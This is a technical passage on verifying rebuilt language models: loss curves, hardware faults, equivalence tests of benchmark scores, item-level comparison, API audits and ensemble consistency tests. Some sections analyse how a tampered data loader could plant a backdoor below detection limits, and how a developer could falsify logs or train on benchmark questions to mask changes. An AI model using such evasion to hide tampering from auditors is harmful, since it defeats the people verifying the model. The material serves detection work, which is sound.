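Hardware faults are a good test of the criterion because they are real changes to the toolchain that nobody designed to escape notice. Silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong numbers without raising an error, is common in large runs. Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while the company trained Gemini. ByteDance used a version of OpGuard that runs alongside normal training and slows it by at most about 1 percent. It found 21 machines with this fault, all of which had passed the manufacturers' health checks.

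In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied the effect on real hardware, using 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, with software that fixed the order of every instruction. All 15 healthy machines produced identical results, so any difference had to come from the faulty chips.

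The share of wrong values in the attention layers' output ranged from about 3 percent on the worst machine to below one in a trillion on others, and three machines made no errors in this test. The effect on the gradient was modest on every machine, and the norm of the error never exceeded 5.1 percent of the correct gradient's norm.

Ma and colleagues then let the errors accumulate while they trained a language model from scratch. On their plot, the loss curves of all 15 faulty machines coincide with the healthy machine's, yet the weights drifted steadily away from the correct values. One machine made no errors until step 450, and then its weights began to drift quickly too. On most machines the weights drifted at similar rates, regardless of how often the chip made errors. The instability that Summers and Dinneen found seems to account for most of the drift after the first error.

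Anyone comparing the loss curves by eye would have accepted every one of these runs as a match. Subtracting the exact losses would very probably have revealed the differences, since two models with different weights almost never have the same loss to the last digit. But subtraction would have worked only because the software was deterministic.

The loss does react to some faults. When Ma and colleagues adapted Mistral 7B to answer multiple-choice questions, several faulty machines produced spikes in the loss, though training usually recovered. On one machine the spike came near the end, and the finished model answered every test question incorrectly. The same machine produced normal curves and normal results on other question sets, so a machine that produces a normal curve in one run may still produce a spike in another.

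### How often a loss test accepts a faulty run

Fifteen machines are too few to estimate how often a loss test fails. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated the faults instead. The team, mostly at NVIDIA, used the circuit design of the H100 GPU to work out how more than 6,000 permanent defects would distort the chip's results. They then inserted these distortions into 7,664 complete training runs of two versions of GPT-2, with 124 and 355 million weights. In each run, one of 16 GPUs had a simulated defect, which corrupted anywhere from one step in a thousand to every step.

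They found four patterns:

- **Spike and recover:** the loss jumps occasionally but returns to its normal course.
- **Spike and degrade:** the jumps become so frequent that training stalls and the loss climbs.
- **Silent degradation:** the loss never jumps, but it settles above the normal level.
- **Gradual drift:** the loss looks normal throughout while the weights move further and further from those of a fault-free run.

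Tyagi and colleagues counted a finished model as unchanged if its perplexity was within 1 percent of the normal value, a difference of about 0.01 nats in the loss. They chose this margin because repeated runs without faults varied by up to 1 percent. The table gives the outcomes for the smaller model in three number formats.

| Format | Unchanged | Changed | Training failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
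| BF16 (16 bits, wider range) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

All of these runs had an altered toolchain, so the "unchanged" column is the false acceptance rate of a test that compares the final loss with a tolerance of 0.01 nats. The rate is well over half in every format. It depends on the mix of defects the researchers chose, and many of the accepted runs had defects that rarely became active and may have done no harm. But drifting models of the larger size also scored lower on two language tests despite nearly normal perplexity, so at least some of the accepted faults seem to have mattered.

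*TrainSDC* helps explain why some errors barely affect the loss curve at first. Xia and colleagues flipped bits in the output of one part of the model at a time, in 1 percent of the training steps. They recorded the largest change in the loss and the change that remained at the end. Errors in most parts of the forward pass caused a large jump that soon faded. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how strongly one word attends to another, hardly moved the loss at first but left the largest change at the end. The immediate effect is small because the attention layer turns these numbers into proportions that add up to one, then adds its output to a much larger running signal. But the model attends to the wrong words while it learns, which distorts the updates to its weights.

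In a further test with models of about 0.6 and 1 billion weights, Xia and colleagues corrupted ten values at a time, 813 times in all, and the final loss rose by 0.023 and 0.017 nats. An alarm for sudden jumps in the loss made almost no difference to the result. A rebuild that reused the seed should reveal these rises, because they are about 40 times as large as the differences between fault-free repeats of the smaller models with the same seed. A rebuild with a new seed probably would not, since Kim and colleagues saw about as much variation between seeds.

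### What 250 documents do to the average

The same dilution affects training data that somebody has added on purpose. Suppose an altered data loader slips in 250 extra documents of 1,000 tokens each, which could be enough to plant a backdoor. Suppose also that the documents are so odd that the model's loss on each of their tokens is 3 nats higher than on ordinary text. They then add

250 × 1,000 × 3 = 750,000 nats

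to the total loss of the run. The effect on the average depends on how much other text there is:

750,000 / 200 million tokens = 0.00375 nats

750,000 / 400 billion tokens = 0.0000019 nats

The first figure is for a run the size of Kim and colleagues', and the second is for one the size of OPEN-1B. Both figures are generous, because a model gets better at predicting similar documents as it sees more of them, which shrinks the excess.

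Even the larger effect would be hard to detect with new seeds. If the losses of honest runs have a standard deviation of 0.008 nats, the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.008, or about 0.011, which is three times the effect of the documents. An 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level would then require about 70 runs with the altered data loader and 70 without. In the run of 400 billion tokens, the effect is 2,000 times smaller, and no realistic number of runs would be enough.

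How visible the documents are in the loss curve depends on how they are distributed. If all 250 landed in one step of OPEN-1B, they would raise that step's loss by about 0.16 nats, which might be visible as a small spike. Spread evenly over the run, they would appear about once every 320 steps, and each would raise its step's loss by 0.0006 nats, which the normal jitter between batches would hide completely in a plot. A deterministic rebuild that follows the declared recipe would still expose the first document, because the difference between the curves would be exactly zero until the step containing it and nonzero from then on.

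Comparing loss curves assumes that the reference curve is genuine. A developer who controls the training code also controls the log, and could leave the extra documents out when computing the average loss. The curve would then change only through the documents' effect on the weights. The developer could also publish invented numbers. Loss curves are therefore better for finding accidents in one's own training than for checking someone who may be cheating.

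Widening the tolerance to allow for legitimate differences makes an attack even harder to detect, because those differences can be far larger than the attack's effect. Rhyner and colleagues saw a 1 percent gap in loss between two vendors' chips. At a loss of 3 nats, that is 0.03 nats, or 16,000 times the effect of the 250 documents in the larger run. A declared change of number format, such as Gensyn's choice of 8-bit integers over 16-bit floating-point numbers for OPEN-1B, also changes the curve without any tampering. If a rebuild uses a different format from the original, its loss curve can show that training went roughly as expected, but not that the data were the same.

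## Matching evaluation scores

The fifth criterion compares the two models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. Few people care about a model's loss for its own sake; they want the model to answer questions, write code or translate. If the reference model gets 70 percent right and the rebuild gets 69.6 percent, many developers would call the rebuild a success. The comparison works even if the models use different number formats, and it requires only the reference model's recorded scores, not its weights or logs.

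Two models' scores are comparable only if both are tested under the same conditions. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, scored one model's answers to a set of school math problems twice, changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from the model's text. The score rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent. Comparing a new score with a published one therefore requires the original scoring program as well as the questions.

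### Why "no significant difference" proves little

People usually test whether chance alone could explain the gap between two scores. If it could, they often report "no significant difference" and treat the models as equivalent. Suppose the reference model answers 70 percent of 200 questions correctly, and the rebuild answers 66 percent of another 200. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from the rebuild scoring about 13 points worse to 5 points better. The gap is not significant, but the rebuild could still be much worse. With 20,000 questions each, a gap of one point would be significant, although it might not matter. A rebuild that differs from the reference is therefore more likely to pass this kind of test when the developer uses fewer questions.

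The mistake is common. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model, which stores its weights with fewer digits to save memory, was as good as the original. None included a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equivalent, and five included too little information to assess numerically.

### The equivalence test

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first chooses a margin m, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and then tries to rule out two possibilities:

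1. The rebuild's true score is lower than the reference model's by m or more.
2. The rebuild's true score is higher than the reference model's by m or more.

The models count as equivalent only if the data rule out both that the true difference in scores is m or more and that it is −m or less. Each possibility is tested with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, so statisticians call the procedure TOST, for two one-sided tests. It is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and m. The risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most 5 percent, not 10, because the true difference cannot lie beyond both limits at once.

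*MisconceptDialogue* (2026) applies the test to language models working as math tutors under six conditions, with 530 dialogues per condition. Two conditions had success rates 0.6 points apart, with an interval from −3.6 to 4.7, so they were equivalent at a margin of five points. Another pair differed by 2.1 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 6.2, and was equivalent only at a margin of ten. Of the 15 pairs, 3 were equivalent at five points and all 15 at ten.

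The tester should choose the margin before the test and justify it, because the margin can decide the result. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, partly because 3 points is only about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. For a rebuilt model, the obvious basis for the margin is how much the scores of honest rebuilds differ from one another.

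### How many questions the test needs

Let v be the variance, for a single question, of the difference between the two models' marks. With n questions, the measured difference has a standard error of √(v/n). To pass both tests, it has to stay at least 1.645 standard errors inside the margin at either end. If the true difference is zero, chance pushes the measured one more than 1.282 standard errors in a given direction 10 percent of the time, and so in one direction or the other 20 percent of the time. For an 80 percent chance of passing, the margin must therefore equal 1.645 + 1.282 standard errors, which gives

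n = v · (1.645 + 1.282)² / m²

Suppose both models have a true accuracy of 70 percent and the margin is one percentage point, or 0.01. If each model answers its own random sample of questions, v = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and each needs about 36,000 questions. If both answer the same questions, only questions that exactly one model gets right contribute to the difference. If these make up 10 percent of the test, v = 0.10 and about 8,600 questions are enough.

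A two-point margin would require only a quarter as many questions. But the number rises quickly if there is a small real difference between the models. If the rebuild is actually half a point worse and the margin is one point, the paired test needs about 25,000 questions for the same chance of passing.

Singh measured how often compressed models and their originals disagree about which questions they get right. The median was 14 percent on MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects, and 4.8 percent on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. At a margin of one point, the formula gives about 12,000 questions for MMLU and 4,100 for GPQA. GPQA is harder but needs fewer questions because the number depends on how often the models disagree. Singh's own figures are about 28 percent lower because they use 0.842 in place of 1.282. With 0.842, if the true difference is zero, a model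 has an 80 percent chance of passing each of the two tests but only about a 60 percent chance of passing both.

The randomness in a chatbot's answers adds another error. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 20 repeated evaluations of nine models on math problems. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, and they varied most on two competitions with only 30 and 40 problems. A tester can reduce this error by averaging several answers to each question, or remove it by always taking the model's most probable word. Neither method reduces the error that comes from the choice of questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports standard deviations below half a point for repeated evaluations without random answers. It warns against using these deviations to judge whether two models differ, because most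 of the uncertainty comes from which questions are in the test.

### Variation between training runs

The formula tells a tester whether two finished models are about equally good. Whether a rebuild came from an unaltered toolchain is a separate question, because honest training runs produce models of different quality. If σ is the standard deviation of the true score between honest runs, the measured difference between one rebuild and one reference model has a variance of

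2σ² + v/n

More questions reduce the second term but leave the first unchanged.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled 50 training runs of language models to study how much honest runs differ, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. The seeds determined the initial weights and the packing of documents into batches. For a given size, accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model. Their loss spiked during training, and the finished models did markedly worse than the other eight. A tolerance based on those eight would probably have rejected the two runs as rebuilds, even though nobody had tampered with the toolchain.

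Some of the benchmarks in this study were too hard for any of the models, which all scored about as well as guessing. On such a benchmark, two models of this kind will get matching scores almost regardless of their training.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to an actual test of rebuilds. It used 75 published models with about a billion weights each, trained from three seeds on each of 25 datasets. Each model's average score on ten benchmarks varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.58 points. For two runs that differ only in seed, the difference in average score has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.58, or 0.82 points, so about 22 percent of such pairs differ by more than a point.

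Chang and colleagues then trained one of the models four more times on their own hardware, for the full 100 billion tokens each time. They accepted a rerun with average score x if

z = |x − x̄| / (σ · √(4/3)) ≤ 2

where x̄ is the average of the three published runs on the same data, 57.89. The factor √(4/3) allows for the chance variation in x̄ itself, which has a variance of σ²/3. A rerun could therefore land up to 1.34 points above or below 57.89.

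| Shared with the original run | Average score | z |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 58.13 | 0.36 |
| Initial weights and data order | 57.82 | 0.10 |
| Initial weights only | 57.35 | 0.81 |
| Data order only | 56.82 | 1.60 |

All four passed, including the two that changed the data order or the initial weights. This is good evidence that the new hardware and software trained models properly, but the test cannot establish that a rebuild used the original seed. Like every test that looks for a difference, it also becomes easier to pass as the spread between honest runs grows. By the same formula, an altered toolchain that lowered the true average by one point would pass about 69 percent of the time, and one that lowered it by two points would pass about 16 percent of the time.

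An equivalence test between two toolchains would avoid this weakness, but it needs repeated runs. The sample size formula still applies, with runs in place of questions and v = 2σ². For σ = 0.58 points and a margin of one point, the formula gives about six runs per toolchain. If OPEN-1B had the same spread, the twelve runs would occupy its 48 GPUs for almost a year.

Part of the spread in scores on a given test does come from the questions. Two models with the same true accuracy get different questions wrong, so one may score higher by luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this luck from differences in true accuracy, using two versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, each fine-tuned (trained further) 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases. The smaller version's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the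 estimated standard deviation of its true accuracy was only 0.21 points. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so a longer test would barely have reduced the spread.

Studies disagree about how stable scores are, probably in part because some average over many benchmarks and others look at single ones. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.56 points for the average of a set of tasks, using models with 1.34 and 3.33 billion weights. Each model had only three seeds, so the lowest of these figures may be luck. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a model with three billion weights were up to 1.6 points apart on a single grammar test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight runs with 1.3 billion weights,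 even when the data order was the same. Fine-tuning can be even less stable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), scores varied between runs about twice as much as the choice of 1,000 test questions would explain.

A developer who can do only one training run can still find out which benchmarks are unstable by comparing scores from its last checkpoints. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with a billion weights, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. The benchmarks that varied most between runs were largely the same ones that fluctuated most between the last checkpoints of a single run. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, one model's scores spanned a range of 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints. However, these fluctuations don't directly measure how far apart two complete runs would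 end up.

### Equal scores, different rules

Two models can also earn the same score by following different rules. The training data and the usual tests don't determine which rule a model learns, a problem that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. If two rules give the same answer to 99 percent of the test questions, their scores can differ by at most one percentage point, even if the other questions are all of one kind and one rule always gets that kind wrong.

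The classic demonstration is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 models started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. On MNLI, the standard test for this task, every model scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On average, a pair of models gave the same answer to 93.1 percent of the questions.

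McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on specially constructed pairs of sentences. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model might classify it as doing so if it had learned that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The models' accuracy on pairs with subject and object swapped ranged from 0 to 66 percent, where guessing would give 50. Models that relied on this shortcut scored as well on the standard test as the others.

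The models varied widely on only one of the constructed test's six categories and were reasonably consistent on the other five. Nearly equal scores on the standard test therefore predicted similar performance fairly well for some kinds of unusual sentence but very poorly for one.

Later work supports the idea that the models that took the shortcut had found a distinct solution and were not just slightly worse versions of the others. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts an analysis of the same 100 models that grouped them by whether a path of low loss connected their weights. Sorting the models by their scores on the constructed sentences gave essentially the same groups.

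These experiments used small models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned for a single task, so the percentages are weak evidence about modern chatbots. But Chang and colleagues found a similar problem in language models that were trained on the same data with different seeds and then given the same safety training. The models were vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around that training.

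But a large spread on a special test does not always mean that models follow different rules. Van der Wal and colleagues also measured gender bias and found large differences between seeds. They suspect the tests were unreliable, for example because they had too few questions or badly written ones.

### Recovered abilities and altered toolchains

Matching scores are a good criterion when someone wants to recover a lost ability. A company that has lost a model's weights or moved to new chips mainly wants to know whether the rebuild can do what the old model did, and it can test that directly on the tasks it cares about. It doesn't need to average over many training runs, because it will use this particular rebuild. If a better score is welcome, the company only has to rule out that the rebuild is worse by the margin or more. With a single one-sided test, 0.842 is the correct value for 80 percent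 power, and the paired example above needs about 6,200 questions instead of 8,600.

Scores are weaker evidence of how a model was made, although they can reveal changes that affect much of the training. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web pages for training, using each to train a model with 400 million weights from five different seeds. The average score on a set of benchmarks was 0.154 with one method and 0.142 with the other, and every run with the first method beat every run with the second. Scores can also reveal some hardware faults that don't show up in the loss, as in Tyagi and colleagues' simulations.

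Variation in scores between seeds easily hides smaller changes, and a backdoor with a rare trigger need not affect the scores at all. Cheating is also easy because the questions in most benchmarks are public. If an altered toolchain made a model worse, the developer could add these questions to the training data to bring the score back up.

### Do broader tests solve the problem?

One possible remedy is to use more benchmarks, covering more kinds of behavior. The BERT experiment supports this, since a second test revealed what the first had missed. A rebuild that matches the reference model in mathematics, coding, translation and grammar has passed a harder test than one that matches it only in mathematics.

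But averaging the results loses much of the benefit. McCoy and colleagues' constructed test covers 30 kinds of sentence. If a model fell from 66 percent to zero on one of them and stayed the same on the rest, its average would fall by only 2.2 points. In a suite of 100 equally weighted tests, the same drop would lower the average by 0.66 points, which is less than the typical difference between two of Chang and colleagues' honest runs.

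The tester can instead require equivalence on every benchmark separately, but an honest rebuild is then more likely to fail. If it has an 80 percent chance of passing each of 30 independent tests, its chance of passing all of them is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1 percent. Raising that to 80 percent takes about 2.2 times as many questions per benchmark, or roughly 19,000 each in the paired example. Even this assumes that the rebuild's true scores equal the reference model's, which is unlikely because scores vary between training runs.

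Adding noisy benchmarks can also make a comparison worse. Heineman and colleagues used benchmarks to predict which training data would work best for a larger model. They found that a selected subset of a benchmark's questions, sometimes fewer than half, could predict this better than the full set. Judging a rebuild is a different task, but questions whose results change from one checkpoint to the next would be of little use there too.

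Even a broader suite contains only the tests someone thought to write. McCoy and colleagues found the difference between their models because they already suspected a particular shortcut and wrote sentences on which it would fail. A tester who doesn't know what an altered toolchain changed has no such suspicion to guide the choice of tests.

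## Matching behavior item by item

A benchmark score shows how many questions a model answered correctly, but not which ones. Comparing the rebuilt model's answers with the reference model's, question by question, keeps that information and needs no new questions. It also needs no answer key, because the reference model's answers are used in place of the correct ones.

### Three ways to measure the difference

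Suppose the reference model and a rebuild take the same five-question test.

| Question | Correct answer | Reference model | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | C | C | C |
| 3 | B | B | D |
| 4 | A | D | D |
| 5 | B | A | B |

Both models score three out of five, but they answer questions 3 and 5 differently, so their fidelity is 60 percent. Researchers call the 40 percent disagreement "churn."

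Someone who can see the models' probabilities can detect differences that never change an answer. Suppose three tokens are possible after some prompt. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the rebuild gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Both models prefer the same token, so they agree on this item. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference distribution P to the rebuild's distribution Q is

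D(P‖Q) = Σ p · ln(p/q) = 0.7·ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.027 nats

The KL divergence is the extra loss the rebuild would have on text that followed the reference model's probabilities. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. A tester would average it over a fixed set of prompts. Rare tokens have little influence on the result. If the rebuild raised one token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 and shrank the others in proportion, the divergence would be only about 0.0007 nats.

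Many companies let customers see only the text a model generates. In that case a tester can collect several replies to the same prompt from each model and ask whether both sets could have come from one source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose the reference model produces "the red car" and "the red bus", and the rebuild produces "the blue car" and "a blue car". The reference model's replies match each other in two positions, and so do the rebuild's. A reply from one model matches a reply from the other in one position on average. The test statistic is

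2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2

A large value means that replies resemble others from the same model more than they resemble the other model's. To see whether chance could explain it, the tester shuffles the replies into new groups and recalculates. Here both of the other ways to form two pairs give −1, so the actual grouping has the largest value. But with only three possible groupings, it would have the largest value by chance a third of the time, so a real test needs many more replies.

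### Tests for models behind an API

Gao and her colleagues designed their test for people who pay a company to run a model through an API, an interface for sending requests over the internet. The company might compress the weights to save money, or it might change the model without telling anyone. In simulations, the test used 25 prompts and ten replies per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. Its power, the probability of detecting a real difference, had a median of 77.4 percent against compressed and watermarked models. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

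The test could also detect light fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B for 42 steps on 1,000 examples of code, then tested it on passages from Wikipedia. The test still detected the change more than half the time. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, and it flagged 11. Some of these services were further from Meta's published weights than a different language model would have been.

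Probabilities make such tests far more sensitive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over several replies. To compare two sets of replies, they take the absolute difference between the averages for each token, then average those differences over tokens. For the three-token example above, that gives (0.154 + 0.405 + 0)/3, or about 0.19. Unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, this measure weights rare and common tokens equally.

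Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five language models. They measured how often an altered model got a higher difference score than an unaltered one, where guessing would give 50 percent. Their method reached 91.5 percent, compared with 67.0 percent for Model Equality Testing and 87.8 percent for a comparison of answers to 100 algebra questions. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, which moved the weights by a Euclidean distance of 0.000013 in the one model for which they give the figure.

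The researchers also monitored 189 commercial endpoints (a particular model at a particular company) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. No company confirmed any of them, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new software running the old one. It also requires log probabilities, which were available from only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for such services.

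Text-only tests have had mixed results since 2024. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that Model Equality Testing detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20 percent of the time, and that running the model on a different software framework could produce a false result. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The test flagged what one service sold as GPT-5, but the paper warns that passing does not certify a service as faithful.

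*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the company running the API. The tester generates many replies to the same prompt with a trusted local copy of the model, scores all the replies and notes where the company's reply ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The prompts look like ordinary traffic, so the company can't easily recognize the test and switch to the right model.

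### What happens when the test has to allow for honest differences

Companies can run the same weights in different ways, for example by making word choice more or less random or by penalizing repetition. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a service with 16 to 19 legitimate configurations instead of a single reference, and counts the service as honest if its replies are compatible with any of them.

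Their test looks for companies that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. For each reply, it calculates

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

where the surprise is the advertised model's loss on each token, added up over the reply. An unusual but honest setting shifts all the replies somewhat, so the test first adjusts for a common shift. It then counts the replies with z above 3 and compares the count with the highest threshold that any of the legitimate configurations requires.

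With 200 requests per audit, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest endpoints at most 6.9 percent of the time. When a different model answered a tenth of the requests, the test had at least a 69 percent chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 settings. The previous release of the same model at the same size was the hardest substitute to detect. In one setting, the test missed it almost every time, even when that release answered a quarter of the requests.

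The older tests did much worse under these conditions. Mei and colleagues adapted Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test to allow for the same range of configurations, and both lost all their power against a 10 percent substitution. The adaptations may not have been the best possible, but the problem applies to any test that measures an overall difference. The threshold has to be high enough for every honest configuration to pass, which lets many dishonest ones pass as well.

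Leaving a legitimate configuration off the list can instead cause false alarms. When the researchers removed repetition penalties, the test flagged the model developer's own service in 26.9 percent of audits of one kind.

### Two rebuilds are two sets of weights

All of these tests ask whether a service runs particular weights. Their null hypothesis, the assumption they try to disprove, is

P_rebuild = P_reference

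where P is a model's distribution of replies. For a retrained model, this is false from the outset unless the bits match. Two honest rebuilds with different seeds have different weights and give somewhat different replies. A test that can detect one step of fine-tuning will reject both of them, and it will also reject a model from an altered toolchain. The rejection therefore gives no information about the toolchain.

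Reusing the seed hardly helps a rebuilt model match the original if the arithmetic is not exact. Summers and Dinneen found that one-bit changes made models differ about as much as new seeds did.

A less sensitive test is not the answer either. With few enough replies, Model Equality Testing would pass most honest rebuilds, but only because it would pass almost anything. The useful null hypothesis is that the rebuild is one more draw from the same population as other honest rebuilds. To test it, someone has to find out how much that population varies:

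1. Train K rebuilds with a trusted toolchain, following the recipe and using a new seed each time.
2. Add the model in question, and give all K + 1 models the same prompts.
3. For each model, calculate its average difference from the other K, using any of the measures above.
4. Count the models whose average is at least as large as that of the model in question, including that model itself, and divide by K + 1.

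If the model in question is honest, it is equally likely to take any place in this ranking. The result of step 4 is therefore a p-value, the probability that an honest model would look at least this unusual. With 19 honest rebuilds, a model that ranks as the most unusual of the 20 has a p-value of 1/20, or 5 percent. With only four rebuilds, the p-value can't fall below 20 percent, however unusual the model is.

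The model being tested can be a rebuild from a new toolchain or, if the verifier doubts that the developer followed the published recipe, the reference model itself. As with scores, passing does not prove equivalence, because proof would require choosing a margin in advance.

### How climate scientists test a new compiler

Climate researchers have used a test of this kind for more than a decade. The Community Earth System Model, a climate simulation with about 1.5 million lines of code, gives slightly different numbers when someone changes the compiler or moves the model to another supercomputer. The differences grow quickly because the simulated weather is chaotic. Scientists used to simulate about 400 years on the new machine and ask a senior colleague whether the climate looked right.

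Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015), in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, replaced that judgment with a statistical test. They ran the simulation 151 times on a trusted machine, each time for one simulated year, changing the initial temperatures by around one part in 100 trillion. Changes this small should not affect the climate, so the spread among the runs shows how much valid runs differ. For each run they recorded the global annual averages of 120 variables.

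Many of these variables rise and fall together, so counting the unusual ones would count the same deviation several times. The researchers used principal component analysis to combine the variables into components that are uncorrelated across the runs, and kept the first 50. To check a new setup, a user runs the simulation three times. A component fails a run if its value is more than two standard deviations from its average in the original runs. The setup fails the test if at least three components each fail at least two of the three runs.

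The researchers chose these limits by simulation to get a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent, and a rough calculation gives a similar rate. A normally distributed component falls more than two standard deviations from its mean about 4.6 percent of the time, so it fails at least two of three runs about 0.6 percent of the time. With 50 independent components, an average of 0.3 fail per test, and three or more fail in about 0.4 percent of tests.

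| Change | Setups tested | Result | Failed components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler, optimization or threading, expected to be harmless | 5 | All passed | 0 to 2 |
| Parameters that should alter the climate | 11 | 10 failed, 1 passed | 9 to 45 in the failures, 1 in the pass |
| Other machines and clusters | 9 | 6 passed, 3 failed | 0 or 1 in the passes, 4 or 5 in the failures |
| Aggressive compiler optimization | 3 | 2 passed, 1 failed | 1, 1 and 38 |

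The deliberate changes included adjustments to the amount of dust in the air and the humidity at which clouds form. The one that passed altered how the simulation smooths small-scale motion. Baker and colleagues think this change probably did affect the simulated climate, but mostly in extremes such as heavy rain, which barely alter a global annual average.

The three machines that failed were borderline cases. The researchers retested two of them, and some of the new runs passed while others failed. Changing the compiler used for the original runs didn't settle whether the machines should pass. The 151 runs differed only in their initial temperatures, so they may not have captured all the legitimate variation between machines.

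The test has also found real errors. An early version failed decisively on one supercomputer, which led to the discovery of a mistake in the cloud-generating code that affected only machines that store the bytes of a number in a particular order. A later version failed on every machine after programmers replaced the sea-ice component, a change that wasn't supposed to affect the climate, and the failure led them to several bugs. But the test doesn't locate the fault, and *Finding the Root Causes of Statistical Inconsistency* describes that search as a challenge in itself because the code is so large.

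The procedure carries over to AI training fairly directly. The tiny temperature change corresponds to a one-bit change in the initial weights, and the climate variables correspond to scores or answers. But this use of principal components requires more runs than variables, so a developer with ten honest rebuilds could not use it to compare 120 aspects of behavior. A rare trigger would also be even harder to detect in an average than heavy rain is.

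### The spread among 1,600 small networks

Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues applied a similar approach to neural networks in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024). They trained 1,600 small classifiers to tell vehicles from animals, changing only the random seed, and tested them on 8,000 pictures.

In a related experiment with 200 networks for each source of randomness, they counted the pictures on which pairs of networks disagreed.

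| What varied | Disagreements per pair | Share of the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 270 to 481 | 3.4 to 6.0% |
| Order of the data | 218 to 1,174 | 2.7 to 14.7% |
| Both | 327 to 1,184 | 4.1 to 14.8% |

Typical networks were about 91 percent accurate. If two made mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 16 percent of the pictures (2 × 0.09 × 0.91). Most of the networks listed individually in the paper disagreed with the others on only about 6 percent, so honest runs share many of their mistakes.

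The researchers wanted a measure that also reflects a network's confidence. For each picture, they took the difference between the network's scores for the two categories, then compared the distribution of these differences with the average distribution over many networks. A standard statistical test was too strict, since with enough data it rejects networks for trivial differences. So they calculated the trimming level, the smallest share of a network's results that they had to discount for the test to accept the rest. The method is nonparametric, so it doesn't assume the results follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

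Banerjee and colleagues list nine networks from the same unaltered training program, with accuracies between 91.1 and 91.8 percent. Seven had trimming levels below 3 percent, but the other two had levels of 13 and 20 percent. A verifier who had seen only the first seven might have set the limit at 5 percent and wrongly rejected the other two. The paper recommends trying at least 30 seeds, because randomly chosen groups of that size always represented the whole population well, while about a fifth of the groups of three did not.

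The trimming level, however, compares all of a network's results as one collection rather than item by item, so two networks could have the same distribution but be confident about different pictures. The study also included no altered toolchains, so it measures variation among unaltered toolchains but not how well the method would detect tampering.

Total disagreement has a different weakness in that it can miss small alterations. If an alteration changes a network's answers on eight of the 8,000 pictures, the network's average disagreement with the other networks changes by at most eight. This average ranged from 459 to 552 among the nine honest networks, so the alteration would not stand out.

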